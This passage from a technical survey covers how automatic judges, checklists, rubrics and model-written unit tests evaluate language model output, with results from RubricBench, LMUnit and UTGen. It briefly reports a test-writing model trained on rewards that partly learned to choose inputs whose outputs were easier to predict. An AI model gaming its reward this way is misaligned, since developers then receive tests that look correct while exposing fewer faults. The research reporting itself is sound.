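Saad-Falcon and colleagues later compared LMUnit with models from 2025 on RewardBench 2, a harder benchmark. They gave each category of request its own test, such as "Does the response arrive at the correct solution?" for mathematics. A version of LMUnit built on Qwen2.5-72B scored 82.1, while Claude Opus 4 scored 77.5 with the same tests. But on the mathematics questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 81.1 with an ordinary judging prompt, while LMUnit scored 72.7. A judge probably needs to be able to solve a problem to tell whether an answer to it is correct,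 and training in scoring doesn't provide that ability.

By 2026, developers could also use classifiers such as TypeSafe's Jev and Perplexity's Decider. Like LMUnit when it gives no reasons, they return probabilities without an explanation. Rao and Callison-Burch compared them with language models on two sets of yes/no items, one for chemistry answers by college students and one for chatbot replies from HealthBench. The language models judged one item at a time. The cost column covers all nine sets in the study.

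| Judge | Chemistry answers, % correct | HealthBench, % correct | Cost relative to Jev |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 81.0 | 77.1 | 1 |
| Decider | 80.3 | 75.4 | 0.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 77.8 | 70.4 | 29 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 76.1 | 79.6 | 325 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 79.2 | 76.4 | 66 |

The classifiers did about as well as the language models at a small fraction of the cost. But the language models in the table come from their makers' cheaper ranges, and the comparison did not include LMUnit, so it doesn't show whether LMUnit would still beat a good prompted judge. Going by the human labels, every judge in the table was wrong on roughly a fifth or more of the items, which is a high error rate for a release gate.

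### From verdicts to one score

The most common way to combine verdicts is the plain mean, which is the pass rate for yes/no items. It weights all items equally. On a ten-item checklist, a reply that promises the wrong refund but passes every other item scores 90 percent, the same as a reply whose only fault is a missing greeting.

Weights can separate these cases. Autorubric also allows penalties, which it subtracts from the points earned before dividing by the total of the positive weights. It then raises negative results to 0. The earlier rubric gives 80 points for the right amount and 20 for the fee. If it also had a penalty of 40 for promising a voucher, a reply with the right amount, the fee and a voucher would score (80 + 20 − 40) / 100, or 0.6. A reply with the wrong amount, the fee and a voucher would come to −0.2, so it would get 0. Badly chosen weights can make a score worse than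 a plain mean.

Instead of choosing the weights themselves, developers can learn them from people's preferences. Saad-Falcon and colleagues scored pairs of answers on eight global tests, covering qualities such as accuracy, clarity and safety. The total score of an answer is

w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w₈s₈,

where each s is the score on one test and each w a weight between 0 and 1. A search procedure tried 200 sets of weights, using earlier results to choose the next set, and looked for the one that most often gave the preferred answer the higher total. The researchers learned the weights on half of RewardBench and checked them on the other half. The plain mean picked the preferred answer 91.0 percent of the time. One set of learned weights raised this to 92.2 percent, and separate weights for each section of the benchmark raised it to 93.4.

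A single test, "Is the response helpful?", reached 91.6 percent, and averaging it with seven more tests did not improve on that until the weights were right. Saad-Falcon and colleagues do not expect the weights to suit other data. The method also needs the same tests to recur across many answers, so an airline could learn how much its customers care about clarity, but not how to weight an item that appears on only one customer's checklist.

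With a weighted score, passing many minor items can make up for a serious failure, unless the serious item has enough weight that failing it alone makes the score low. A stricter rule is to require the answer to pass every item, which would reject the reply with the wrong refund whatever else it gets right.

When an answer must pass every item, one mistake by the judge is enough to fail a good answer. If each of ten items wrongly fails a good answer 5 percent of the time, and the errors are independent, a good answer has a 0.95¹⁰ chance of passing all ten, or about 0.60, so the rule rejects about 40 percent of good answers. With 33 items, the average number in OCTOBENCH, it would reject about 82 percent. For the rule to reject less than 5 percent of good answers with ten items, each item could wrongly fail only about one good answer in 200.

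The errors are unlikely to be fully independent. If the same 5 percent of good answers failed every item, the rule would reject only that 5 percent. Error rates also differ between judges and between items. The lenient judge in Zhu's study rarely overlooked a point. At its error rates, a ten-item rule would reject only about 1 percent of good answers, but an answer with one serious omission would have roughly a one in ten chance of passing. Five of the 130 checklist items accounted for 25 of the judge's 85 errors, which suggests that fixing a few bad items can remove many of the errors. Zhu therefore recommends reporting error rates for each item as well as for the whole checklist.

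A developer can also combine the two rules by making only the critical items compulsory and averaging the rest. If the airline makes the items on the amount and the fee compulsory, and each wrongly fails 5 percent of good replies, together they reject just under 10 percent of good replies.

### Predicting a verdict without the answer

All these rules assume that a judge's verdict depends on the answer. Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (September 2026) tested this assumption in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*. They had four language models reply to medical conversations from HealthBench, and used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to judge whether each reply met the physicians' criteria. They then trained a small text classifier to predict the verdicts from the wording of each criterion, without seeing the conversation or the reply.

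On criteria outside its training data, the classifier reached a balanced accuracy of 0.80 to 0.88, depending on which model wrote the replies. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of passes and the share of fails that the classifier predicted correctly, so guessing gives 0.5. Plain accuracy would be misleading because always predicting the more common verdict would have been right 78 to 89 percent of the time on the main HealthBench set. The classifier also did better than chance on ResearchRubrics, a set of criteria for research reports. Criteria that led to a "fail" tended to be longer and more often contained words such as "not" and "fails".

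This alone does not show that the judge ignored the replies, because some criteria are harder to meet than others. Without reading the replies, a person could guess that most pass "Is the reply polite?" and that fewer pass "Does the reply state the 24-hour deadline?", so even a perfect judge's verdicts would be partly predictable from the criteria.

Bagaria and colleagues therefore ran two more experiments in which difficulty could not explain the result as easily. In the first, another model wrote one reply to meet a criterion and one to violate it. The judge correctly passed the first and failed the second in only 37.7 percent of 493 pairs. It did the reverse in 17.8 percent and gave both replies the same verdict in the rest. Tossing a coin for each reply would get 25 percent of pairs right.

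In the second experiment, the reply stayed the same and a model reversed the meaning of the criterion. The verdict changed for 16.8 percent of replies by the model Gemma and 32.2 percent of replies by the model Llama. These figures are harder to interpret because a reply can fail both versions of the criterion. For example, a reply that never mentions aspirin fails both "recommends aspirin" and "advises against aspirin". The judge failed 82 percent of Gemma's replies under both versions, and some of those verdicts may have been correct.

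The first experiment is better evidence that the judge missed what was in the replies, although even after a manual check, some replies may not have met or violated the criterion as intended. The judge was also a small model from 2024, so its error rates may not apply to newer models. Bagaria and colleagues caution that the wording of a criterion was associated with the verdict, but they did not establish that it caused the verdict.

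## Do generated checklists make automatic judgments more accurate?

Researchers usually call an automatic judge accurate if its verdicts match people's. They ask people to grade a set of answers, or to pick the better of two, and then test whether a judge agrees with them more when it uses a checklist. Checklists written by people clearly help in these tests. Checklists written by models make some judges more accurate on some tasks and make others less accurate, unless the model writing the checklist can learn from people's past choices.

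### Agreement between judges

*CheckEval* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024) tested 12 judges on news summaries from SummEval and chatbot replies from Topical-Chat, all of which people had already rated. For comparison, the judges also used G-Eval, in which a judge gives each quality, such as fluency, a single grade on a short scale.

To build the checklists, people broke each quality into narrower ones and wrote yes/no questions such as "Are all words in the sentence spelled correctly?" GPT-4o then wrote variations, such as a question about the spelling of names, and removed questions that overlapped or did not fit. An answer's score was its share of "yes" verdicts.

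The 12 judges' average rank correlation with people's ratings rose from 0.40 to 0.48 on the summaries and from 0.48 to 0.55 on the chatbot replies. On the summaries, GPT-4o's correlation rose from 0.32 to 0.50, but GPT-4 Turbo's rose only from 0.51 to 0.52. On the chatbot replies, Mistral-Small's correlation fell from 0.58 to 0.47.

Most of the average gain came from the questions that people wrote. Without GPT-4o's additions, the checklists still reached 0.46 and 0.53, so the additions contributed about 0.02. Lee and colleagues had also tried letting a model choose the narrower qualities, but it mixed up the benchmark's criteria, such as coherence and fluency.

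The judges' agreement with each other improved more than their agreement with people. One measure of agreement, Fleiss' kappa, is 1 for perfect agreement and around 0 for chance agreement. It rose from 0.19 to 0.48 on the summaries and from 0.34 to 0.45 on the chatbot replies. Krippendorff's alpha, a related measure, started much lower, at 0.09 and 0.06, so the gains look larger. The three largest open models reached 0.67 on both sets with the checklist, while the three smallest reached only 0.24 and 0.17. Yes/no answers leave less room for disagreement than grades do, but Lee and colleagues report that this does not explain the whole gain.

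*Agreement Without Alignment* found that the two kinds of agreement diverged on SummEval. Its five judges, which were much newer and included Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, reached an alpha of 0.54 with G-Eval's prompts and no checklist. The two papers may have calculated alpha differently, but newer judges seem to disagree less, so a checklist has less disagreement to remove.

Claude Opus 5.5 also split the benchmark's grading guidelines into lists of narrower criteria, although the judges still gave one grade per quality. Alpha fell from 0.58 to 0.56, and the correlation with experts fell from 0.50 to 0.48, though this second drop may be due to chance. Claude then rewrote the criteria on which the judges had disagreed most. Alpha rose to 0.65, but the correlation with experts was still only 0.49. Claude had no examples of human grading, so it could narrow an ambiguous criterion to one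 interpretation but could not check whether the experts shared it.

### What explicit tests do for people

Saad-Falcon and colleagues ran two studies with people. In one, 15 experienced annotators chose the better of two answers to each of 20 queries. One group chose without guidance, another first assessed the answers against a general five-point specification, and a third first answered a set of tests written for each query.

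| Guidance | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa | Queries with full agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71% | 0.04 | 3 of 20 |
| General specification | 80% | 0.32 | 7 of 20 |
| Tests for each query | 86% | 0.52 | 11 of 20 |

This is good evidence that explicit tests make people more consistent, although 20 queries is a small sample. But it is limited evidence about generated tests, because four experienced annotators wrote these by hand, 4 to 8 per query. The annotators chose the answer that passed more tests 89 percent of the time. The tests evidently guided their choices, so a test that left out something important could have led the whole group to the same mistake.

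In the other study, which was about finding errors, 16 researchers and engineers who build language model systems compared LMUnit with an ordinary judge during one or two days of their usual evaluation work. On average, they listed 10.8 relevant features of the answers and 7.4 kinds of error with LMUnit, compared with 4.2 and 3.2 with the judge. All 16 preferred LMUnit, and 13 said it had helped them find faults in how they trained their models. Six reported that changes they then made raised their evaluation scores by at least 10 points.

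These numbers probably overstate the advantage. In the study's sample materials, the ordinary judge only names the better answer, while LMUnit lists tests with "passed" or "failed" beside each. Anyone asked to list kinds of error will find more in a list of tests. The participants rated how important the errors were, but the study does not report an independent check that the errors were real. One sample test fails an answer for not detailing the challenges covered by a particular federal plan for health records, although the question does not mention that plan. The study does show that developers find itemised results more useful for diagnosis than a bare verdict.

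### Global tests and prompt-specific tests

Saad-Falcon and colleagues used RewardBench to examine whether itemised tests improve the verdict itself. LMUnit scored pairs of answers on either the global tests described earlier or prompt-specific tests that Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote. The table shows how often LMUnit picked the better answer, including on the section of difficult chat requests.

| Tests | All sections, % correct | Difficult chat, % correct |
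|---|---|---|
| One global test ("Is the response helpful?") | 91.6 | 86.0 |
| Eight global tests, equal weights | 91.0 | 79.9 |
| One prompt-specific test | 84.8 | 78.6 |
| Eight prompt-specific tests, equal weights | 81.8 | 67.6 |

The generated prompt-specific tests made the judge less accurate, and using eight tests was worse than using one. Giving each test 20 percent less weight than the one before it brought accuracy back up to 83.3 percent, which suggests that Claude tended to write its best test first.

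A likely reason is that a broad question lets the judge detect any error, such as a wrong deadline that tests for the amount and the fee would miss.

This seems to contradict Dhole, who found question-specific criteria better than general ones, but people wrote all the criteria in that comparison. Specific criteria can be better in principle even though Claude 3.5 Sonnet was not good at writing them. Saad-Falcon and colleagues conclude that generating effective prompt-specific tests is still difficult.

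### Using a checklist only when the judge wavers

A checklist may be unnecessary if a judge already gives the same verdict every time. In *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?*, Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues (2025) had a judge assess each case ten times without a checklist, then use one only if its verdicts varied by more than a set amount.

GPT-4o wrote the checklists in six ways. One used a plain prompt. Four others asked for half as many items, one and a half times as many, items that anticipate possible answers, or a critique and revision of the first draft. The sixth used the prompt from TICK, the method that generates a checklist from the instruction. The eight judges were GPT-4o and seven open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters.

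On LLMBar, a set of 885 pairs of answers, many of them designed to mislead judges, selective use of checklists brought a statistically significant gain in 20 of the 48 combinations of judge and checklist method. All 20 gains came from four of the eight judges. GPT-4o and Gemma-2-9B improved with all six methods, Qwen2.5-7B with five and Qwen2.5-32B with three. Both the judges with significant gains and those without included small and larger models, so size does not explain the difference.

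Even without the selective rule, six of the eight judges did worst on these pairs when they had no checklist. GPT-4o, however, did worse with the revised checklists than with none.

The judges also graded 250 answers from InFoBench on a scale from 1 to 5. Using checklists selectively brought no significant gain in any of the 48 combinations, and no method of writing checklists was always best. For each judge, some checklist settings did better than using no checklist and others did worse, so a developer who picked the wrong method could have ended up with less accurate grades.

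For example, one InFoBench request asks which programming language a line of code is written in. Experts graded one answer 5 out of 5, and so did Qwen2.5-7B without a checklist. One question in the generated checklist was whether the answer identified a certain function as characteristic of C, which the request did not require. Qwen2.5-7B gave the answer a lower grade when it used this checklist.

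Such items may do less harm when a judge compares two answers. If neither answer explains how it identified the language, both fail the item and their order stays the same. When a judge grades a single answer, the same item lowers the grade. A release gate also assesses one answer at a time, so the results for direct scoring are more relevant to it than the gains in pairwise comparison.

### RubricBench

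A judge can reach a wrong verdict because the checklist is bad or because it applies a good checklist badly, and these experiments do not separate the two causes. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) separated them in *RubricBench* by giving the same judges different criteria for the same 1,147 pairs of answers. A judge chose which answer was better using no criteria, criteria it had generated from the request, or criteria written by people.

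For the human criteria, two annotators independently wrote yes/no items from the request alone. A senior reviewer then merged the two lists, keeping only items on which the annotators agreed and dropping any that were subjective or inessential. Most requests ended up with four to six items.

The table shows how often each judge picked the answer that people preferred.

| Judge | No criteria, % | Generated criteria, % | Human criteria, % |
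|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2 | 46.7 | 73.4 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8 | 57.8 | 84.9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5 | 54.6 | 82.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 52.0 | 56.4 | 84.7 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 56.4 | 58.0 | 85.3 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 57.3 | 60.4 | 82.5 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9 | 59.3 | 84.2 |

Generated criteria helped every judge, by about 2 to 7 points for all but DeepSeek-v3.2. Replacing them with human criteria added another 22 to 28 points. The best judges reached about 58 to 60 percent with generated criteria and about 85 percent with human ones. Since the judges stayed the same, most of their mistakes must have come from the criteria.

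Two judges scored below 50 percent without criteria, which is worse than tossing a coin. This reflects how Zhang and colleagues chose the pairs. They took pairs from existing benchmarks and kept only those that met at least one of three conditions:

- The request combined several requirements, including unstated ones. For example, an explanation of blockchain for grandparents should avoid jargon.
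- The worse answer looked better, because it was at least 1.5 times as long, had better formatting or sounded more confident.
- Judges made at least two kinds of error when they reasoned about the pair.

A judge that favours long and polished answers will therefore often be wrong here. An airline's ordinary drafts would include many easier cases, so 58 percent does not estimate how often a judge would be right in use. The difference between the columns is more informative, because all three use the same pairs. But that difference would probably shrink on easier material, where judges without criteria already get most pairs right.

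The gap was widest for safety. Gemini-3-Flash chose the preferred answer in 25.3 percent of the safety pairs when it used criteria it had generated itself, and in 91.3 percent when it used human criteria. For DeepSeek-v3.2, the figures were 31.3 and 95.0 percent. Safety pairs make up only 7 percent of the benchmark, or about 80 pairs, so the exact figures are uncertain, but a gap of more than 60 points is far too large to be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues attribute it to the generated checklists lacking criteria for when to refuse. If a checklist is written as though the model should fulfil the request, an answer that rightly refuses will score lower.

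The same assumption causes problems outside safety. One user asked for Java code that converts database queries from SQL to the MongoDB format "to handle all the cases", which is unrealistic. The human criteria required the answer to acknowledge this and state which cases it covered. The generated criteria required particular software libraries and complete coverage, so the judge preferred an answer that claimed to handle everything but contained only a partial converter over one that was honest about its limited scope.

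Zhang and colleagues also compared the content of the generated criteria with that of the human criteria. Five generation methods recovered between 26 and 54 percent of the human criteria, and between 54 and 76 percent of the generated criteria matched no human criterion. CheckEval recovered the most, perhaps because people supply the qualities it starts from.

Generating more criteria did not help. When GPT-4o-mini judged with 32 sampled rubrics instead of 4, its accuracy fell from 48.0 to 46.8 percent. Repeated revision did not help either. In contrast, Gemini-3-Flash reached 75.4 percent accuracy with two randomly picked human criteria per request, and 85.3 percent with eight.

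Even with the human criteria, judges were wrong on at least about 15 percent of pairs. Some pairs are open to dispute, but judges also misapplied the criteria. In one case, the criteria required complete code that the user could paste in directly. The judge noted that an answer failed this requirement but still chose it because it explained the problem better. A developer could avoid this mistake by calculating the result from the verdicts on each item instead of asking the judge for an overall choice.

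### Newer judges and learned criteria

*Support Vector Rubrics* repeated the RubricBench comparison with some newer judges and found no average benefit when judges wrote their own criteria. The last column of the table shows criteria a model learned from people's preferences.

| Judge | No criteria, % | Judge's own criteria, % | Learned criteria, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 56.1 | 51.8 | 80.3 |
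| GPT-OSS-20B | 55.3 | 53.9 | 77.4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 55.2 | 59.0 | 82.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 56.5 | 64.4 | 80.2 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 63.7 | 57.6 | 82.4 |
| Average | 57.4 | 57.3 | 80.6 |

GPT-5.4, which was not part of this average, scored 61.1 percent without criteria and 60.3 percent with its own. With them, it did better on instruction following and general chat but worse on science, code and safety.

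GPT-4o-mini's results also depended heavily on the set-up. On the same benchmark, it scored 40.2 percent without criteria in Zhang and colleagues' experiment and 56.1 percent in the second. Its own criteria helped in the first experiment and hurt in the second. Differences in the prompts probably account for this, and they affected its scores more than having a generated checklist did. Gemini-3-Flash's safety score with its own criteria doubled to 50.0 percent in the repeat, but was still far below the 92.5 percent that GPT-OSS-120B reached with human criteria.

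On more ordinary benchmarks, a judge's own criteria clearly made it less accurate. Across 12 categories from RewardBench, RewardBench 2 and RM-Bench, GPT-OSS-120B averaged 87.0 percent accuracy without criteria and 78.5 percent with its own. On the easy pairs of RM-Bench, it fell from 93.9 to 79.2 percent. When a judge is already right most of the time, a mediocre checklist can distract it from what it would otherwise have noticed. Following precise instructions was one of the few categories that improved, from 67.5 to 70.2 percent. In that category, a model can read most of the criteria directly from the request.

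The learned criteria did much better because a model wrote them from preference data, looking for what separates the better answer from the worse. Training then gave each criterion a weight and taught a small selector which criteria suit which request. Two more rounds focused on pairs the system still got wrong or barely got right, along with new answers written to be plausible but slightly worse than the preferred one. For a new request, the selector picks six criteria from a bank of about 1,000 without seeing the answers.

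With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the learned criteria reached 82.8 percent accuracy on RubricBench, almost the same as the 83.1 percent with human criteria. Accuracy fell to 64.3 percent when all six learned criteria had equal weight. On the safety pairs, the learned criteria reached 83.8 percent, compared with 92.5 percent for the human criteria.

This is the best result for model-written criteria on RubricBench so far, but it required training on about 36,600 human preference pairs. An airline with a few hundred rated replies would probably not do as well. The pairs came from HelpSteer3, which is also a source for Zhang and colleagues' benchmark. The researchers removed overlapping texts, but the criteria may still reflect the tastes of the same group of annotators. The judge also compared two answers side by side on each criterion. When it scored each answer separately, as a release gate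 would have to, it ranked them correctly 79.7 percent of the time.

### Is human preference a fair standard?

All these accuracy figures measure agreement with people's grades or choices, but people disagree with each other, and sometimes with their own criteria. The experts who graded InFoBench's answers from 1 to 5 agreed only loosely, with correlations of 0.35 on the easier requests and 0.52 on the harder ones. In the CheckEval study, three annotators applied the checklists to 20 summaries by hand, and their scores had a correlation of 0.69 with other people's grades for the same summaries. The judges' checklist scores matched the annotators' checklist scores slightly better, at 0.72 to 0.73. Some of the gap between judges and human grades therefore comes from the difference between grading a text as a whole and checking it item by item.

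To find which checklist items made a judge agree less with human grades, Furuhashi and colleagues took checklists that had made Qwen2.5-7B less accurate and removed one item at a time. They then read the 204 items whose removal most improved its agreement with human grades. About 87 percent of them were reasonable things to check, and 77 percent of those overlapped with criteria in checklists that people had written.

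Furuhashi and colleagues take this as a sign that human grading is inconsistent, since people seem to overlook requirements they would put on a checklist themselves. But Qwen2.5-7B is a small model, and it may instead have answered sensible questions wrongly. To tell these explanations apart, someone would have to check the judge's verdict on each item as well as its final grade.

The wording of a criterion also affects the result. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) compared human and model-written rubrics for 100 moral dilemmas. The model-written rubrics covered much of what people had included and added other relevant points. But all 11 models in the main analysis met a larger share of the model-written criteria than of the human ones, by 0.7 to 12.9 percentage points. This was true even when a human and a model criterion made almost the same point. The model's version usually dealt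 with a single consideration, which may have made it easier to satisfy. A low pass rate on human criteria can therefore partly reflect how people phrase them.

Human criteria can also lead a judge to an answer that people did not prefer. On RubricBench, the human and learned criteria in *Support Vector Rubrics* had nearly equal accuracy, but for 26.8 percent of the pairs only one of them led to the right choice, and each was right in about half of those pairs. In one pair, the user wanted a polite email saying they had no partners yet and would follow up later. The human criteria rewarded complete information, so they favoured a long email with topics nobody had requested over the short one that people had preferred.

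Some of the human choices are debatable. Another RubricBench user asked what the savings would be on "120000 for 30 year" without giving an interest rate. The human criteria required the answer to ask for the rate and not to calculate with a guess, and people preferred an answer that did this. Many users might have liked an estimate at 3 percent just as much, if the reply clearly stated that assumption.

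Preference is a sensible standard for such questions, because no one can judge an answer better than the people who will read it. But a customer asking about a refund may well prefer a reply that promises too much to the correct one. The airline should therefore check the judge's verdicts on the amount, the fee and the deadline against its written policy. A judge that predicts customers' preferences well could still fail that check.

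## How does a model write executable tests?

To test a program, a model has to choose an input and state the correct output for it. *Learning to Generate Unit Tests for Automated Debugging* (Prasad, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a function that should return the next palindrome (a number that reads the same backwards) after a given number. The faulty version works only for multiples of 10, so it passes a correct test with the input 120 and the expected output 121. A test with the input 123 and the expected output 131 exposes the bug. If the model miscalculated and expected 141, the faulty function would fail the test, but so would every correct function.

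### Revealing inputs and correct outputs

Prasad and colleagues compare generated tests with a reference program that is known to be correct. For a test with input x and expected output y, they use three measures:

- The attack rate is the percentage of tests where the faulty program and the reference program return different outputs for x.
- Output accuracy is the percentage of tests where y matches the reference program's output.
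- The combined score is the percentage of tests that meet both conditions.

The two conditions are hard to meet together because inputs that expose a subtle bug tend to be unusual cases, whose correct outputs are harder to work out. Prasad and colleagues showed this on 170 short Python programs that contained mistakes by language models but passed 50 to 95 percent of a benchmark's tests. When Qwen2.5-Coder 7B wrote tests from the problem description alone, its attack rate was 26 percent and its output accuracy was 57 percent. When it also saw the faulty program and had to write a test that would break it, the attack rate rose to 40 percent but output accuracy fell to 41 percent. The combined score rose only from 13.5 to 14.7 percent.

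The model's 32-billion-parameter version kept its output accuracy on these programs. But on a broader set of 325 faulty programs, its accuracy fell from 50 to 36 percent when it tried to make them fail.

### UTGen

Prasad and colleagues' UTGen method trains a model to do both at once, starting with programming problems that already have correct solutions.

1. The model damages a correct solution to create a faulty one.
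2. It proposes inputs, and the researchers keep those for which the two programs return different outputs.
3. The correct program supplies the expected output for each input.
4. The model explains why that output follows from the problem description.

In training, the model receives the description and the damaged program, and learns to write the input, the explanation and the output. Once trained, it no longer needs a correct solution. The method produced about 30,000 training examples for each of the smaller models and nearly 70,000 for the 32-billion-parameter one.

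Training with UTGen raised the combined score on the 170 programs from 14.7 to 20.2 percent for the 7B model and from 29.4 to 34.7 percent for the 32B model. These programs contained real mistakes, so training on deliberately inserted bugs also helped with real ones. On 158 programs that failed every test in a benchmark, almost any input exposed the bug. Training raised the 7B model's combined score on these programs from 54 to 72 percent when it was trying to break them, but tests written from the description alone scored 86 percent.

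### UTDebug

Even after training, about two thirds of the 32B model's tests for subtle bugs missed the bug, had a wrong expected output, or both. A model that edits a program to pass a wrong test may introduce new bugs. UTDebug, Prasad and colleagues' debugging procedure, has two safeguards against this.

UTDebug has the model predict the output for the same input eight times and uses the most common prediction as the expected output. If fewer than four predictions agree, UTDebug discards the test.

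The second safeguard undoes bad edits. In each round, the model writes three tests and tries to fix the program using one that fails. UTDebug keeps the edit only if the program passes more of the three tests than before. Suppose the tests for the palindrome function use the inputs 120, 123 and 456, and the faulty function passes only the first. An edit that makes the function always return 131 would pass the second test but fail the first. The function would still pass only one test, so UTDebug would undo the edit.

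The table shows the results for the 170 programs with subtle bugs. A test is useful if it exposes the bug and has the correct output. Without tests, the model criticised and revised the program on its own.

| Source of tests | 7B: useful tests, % | 7B: programs correct after 3 rounds, % | 32B: useful tests, % | 32B: programs correct after 3 rounds, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tests | – | 16.5 | – | 32.9 |
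| Description only | 13.5 | 17.1 | 11.4 | 22.9 |
| Asked to break the program | 14.7 | 24.1 | 29.4 | 40.6 |
| UTGen | 20.2 | 29.4 | 34.7 | 45.3 |

UTGen beats an untrained model that tries to break the program by about 5 points at both model sizes. The 32B model did worse with tests written from the description alone than with no tests. This may be because UTDebug stops when a program passes all its tests, and a faulty program can pass easy ones.

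The vote mattered more than undoing edits. On the broader set of 325 programs, the 7B model with UTGen got 37.5 percent right, compared with 26.2 percent without the vote and 34.4 percent without undoing edits. Without the vote, the model got 30.8 percent right using tests written from the description alone, so UTGen's harder inputs were less useful than easy ones when their expected outputs were unreliable.

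Prasad and colleagues also used the tests to choose among solutions. The 7B model wrote ten solutions to each problem in the HumanEval+ benchmark, and the solution that passed the most UTGen tests was correct 88.0 percent of the time. A model trained to score solutions picked a correct one 83.5 percent of the time.

### Harder inputs or worse predictions?

The trade-off also appears in a newer small model, Qwen3.5-9B. In *Correct Tests Are Not Enough*, Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026) had it write five tests per problem from a written description, without seeing any program. The test inputs could have exposed 24.1 percent of the faulty programs in their collection, but because many expected outputs were wrong, the correct tests exposed only 12.2 percent.

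They then trained one version of the model with rewards for valid and correct tests. Another version was also rewarded for inputs that could expose faulty programs, even if it predicted the wrong output. The first version wrote more correct tests, 47.0 percent compared with 40.7 percent. But its inputs could expose only 21.6 percent of faulty programs, less than before training and less than the second version's 24.4 percent. The first version had partly learned to choose inputs whose outputs were easier to predict. Even so, its correct tests exposed slightly more faulty programs, 14.4 percent compared with 13.7 percent.

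Liang and colleagues also checked whether rewards for exposing faults made the model worse at predicting outputs. They trained a third version that earned this reward only when the expected output was also correct, and had the versions predict outputs for each other's inputs. On identical inputs, the third version was 1.2 points more accurate than the version rewarded only for valid and correct tests. Accuracy was 3.8 points lower on the inputs the third version had chosen, which were harder. Its ability to predict outputs had not declined.

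For larger models, the main difficulty has become finding an input that exposes the bug. *VIBEPASS* (Bansal, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) had 12 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, write tests for 173 faulty solutions to programming puzzles. On average, 86 percent of their inputs were valid, but only 64 percent exposed the bug. When an input did expose the bug, the model's expected output was correct about 96 percent of the time. Overall, 61 percent of tests had both a bug-exposing input and a correct expected output, with rates ranging from 26 percent for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to 80 percent for Claude Opus 4.6.

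These figures come from a favourable setting. Puzzles have exact rules, so a capable model can calculate the correct output, whereas a company's policy may not settle every case. The models also knew that each program had a bug, which a developer testing a new program wouldn't know. When the models first had to decide whether a program had a bug, their average success rate fell to 50 percent.

### Writing down what the code does

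Suppose a program calculates refunds for the airline but deducts the 50-euro fee once per booking instead of once per ticket. For the customer with two 120-euro tickets, it returns 190 euros instead of 140. A model given this program but not the airline's policy may well write a test that expects 190. The faulty program would then pass the test, and a corrected version would fail it.

This happens because the program is often the fullest description of the task the model has. *Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?* (Konstantinou, Degiovanni and Papadakis, 2024) tested four models on code from 24 Java projects. The models were more likely to write expected results that matched what the code did than what its developers intended. They did better when the tests had meaningful names written by developers, probably because the intended behavior is clear from names such as "refundDeductsFeePerTicket".

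A written description of the task reduces the effect of incorrect code on the tests a model writes, but does not remove it. In *Measuring the Influence of Incorrect Code on Test Generation*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) gave 11 models a description of each task along with either correct or incorrect code. On the HumanEval benchmark, 80.4 percent of the tests were right when the models saw correct code, and 57.1 percent when they saw incorrect code. The description was the same in both cases, so the incorrect code must have caused the difference.

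Many testing tools make this worse because they run each new test on the current program, then repair or discard it if it fails. A test that correctly expects 140 euros would fail on the faulty refund program, so the tool would change it or throw it away.

Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, measured how often generated tests pass on faulty code and fail on the correct code. They inserted small faults into 145 past changes to three Python projects, SciPy, Qiskit and pandas, and used only faults that the projects' own tests missed. A model then wrote tests for the faulty versions. Depending on the project, 8 to 17 percent of the tests passed on the faulty code and failed on the correct code. Only 2.4 to 4.8 percent exposed the fault by failing on the faulty code and passing on the correct code. The researchers kept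 these tests to count them, but ordinary tools would have discarded them all because they fail on the code being tested.

Of the tests that passed only on faulty code, 83 to 91 percent still did so after several later changes to the projects. A developer who fixed the fault would see a test fail and have to work out whether the fix or the test was wrong.

One remedy is to hide the code when the model predicts the output. Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues (2026), in *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs*, tried this on 6,066 faults, deliberately chosen to be hard to find, in Python programs written by five models. With ordinary generated tests, the inputs made about a third of the faulty programs behave incorrectly, but the expected outputs caught only 1 to 2 percent. The researchers then gave a model the inputs that triggered faults and the task description, but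 not the program, and asked it for the expected outputs.

Detection rose by about 6.6 percentage points on average. In the best case, with GPT-5-mini on tasks that use many software libraries, it rose from 1.0 to 28.6 percent. But detection improved under only one of the three methods that Hamidi and colleagues used to select tests, and did not change under the other two. They attribute the lack of change to the fact that only the tests' expected outputs were different, but that was also true under the method where detection improved.

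Prasad and colleagues found that seeing a faulty program helps a model choose a test input that exposes the fault. However, the program also misleads the model about the correct output. These results suggest that a developer could show the program to one model, which chooses the input, and give only that input and the written policy to a second model, which predicts the output.

If the exact output is too hard to predict, the test can check a property of it instead. *LLM-Based Test Generation* (2026) gives the example of sorting a list. A test can check that the items are in order, that none are missing or added, and that the original list is unchanged. If two items tie, a test that expects one of them first may reject a correct program, because the task did not specify how to order ties. Property tests avoid this kind of false rejection, but they can miss errors, as with the assertion about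 leap years.

### Checking text and tool use with code

Code can also test a written answer. The request is already fixed, so the test author only has to decide what to look for in the answer. In *Self-play with Execution Feedback* (2024), a model writes functions that check whether text follows an instruction. One example instruction asks for text in Shakespearean style with no more than 50 tokens. A short function can count the tokens but can't recognise the style. *VerIF* (2025) therefore divides the work between code and a judge. Code was more accurate on requirements such as length and keywords, and the judge on those such as style. Using each where it was stronger worked much better than using either alone.

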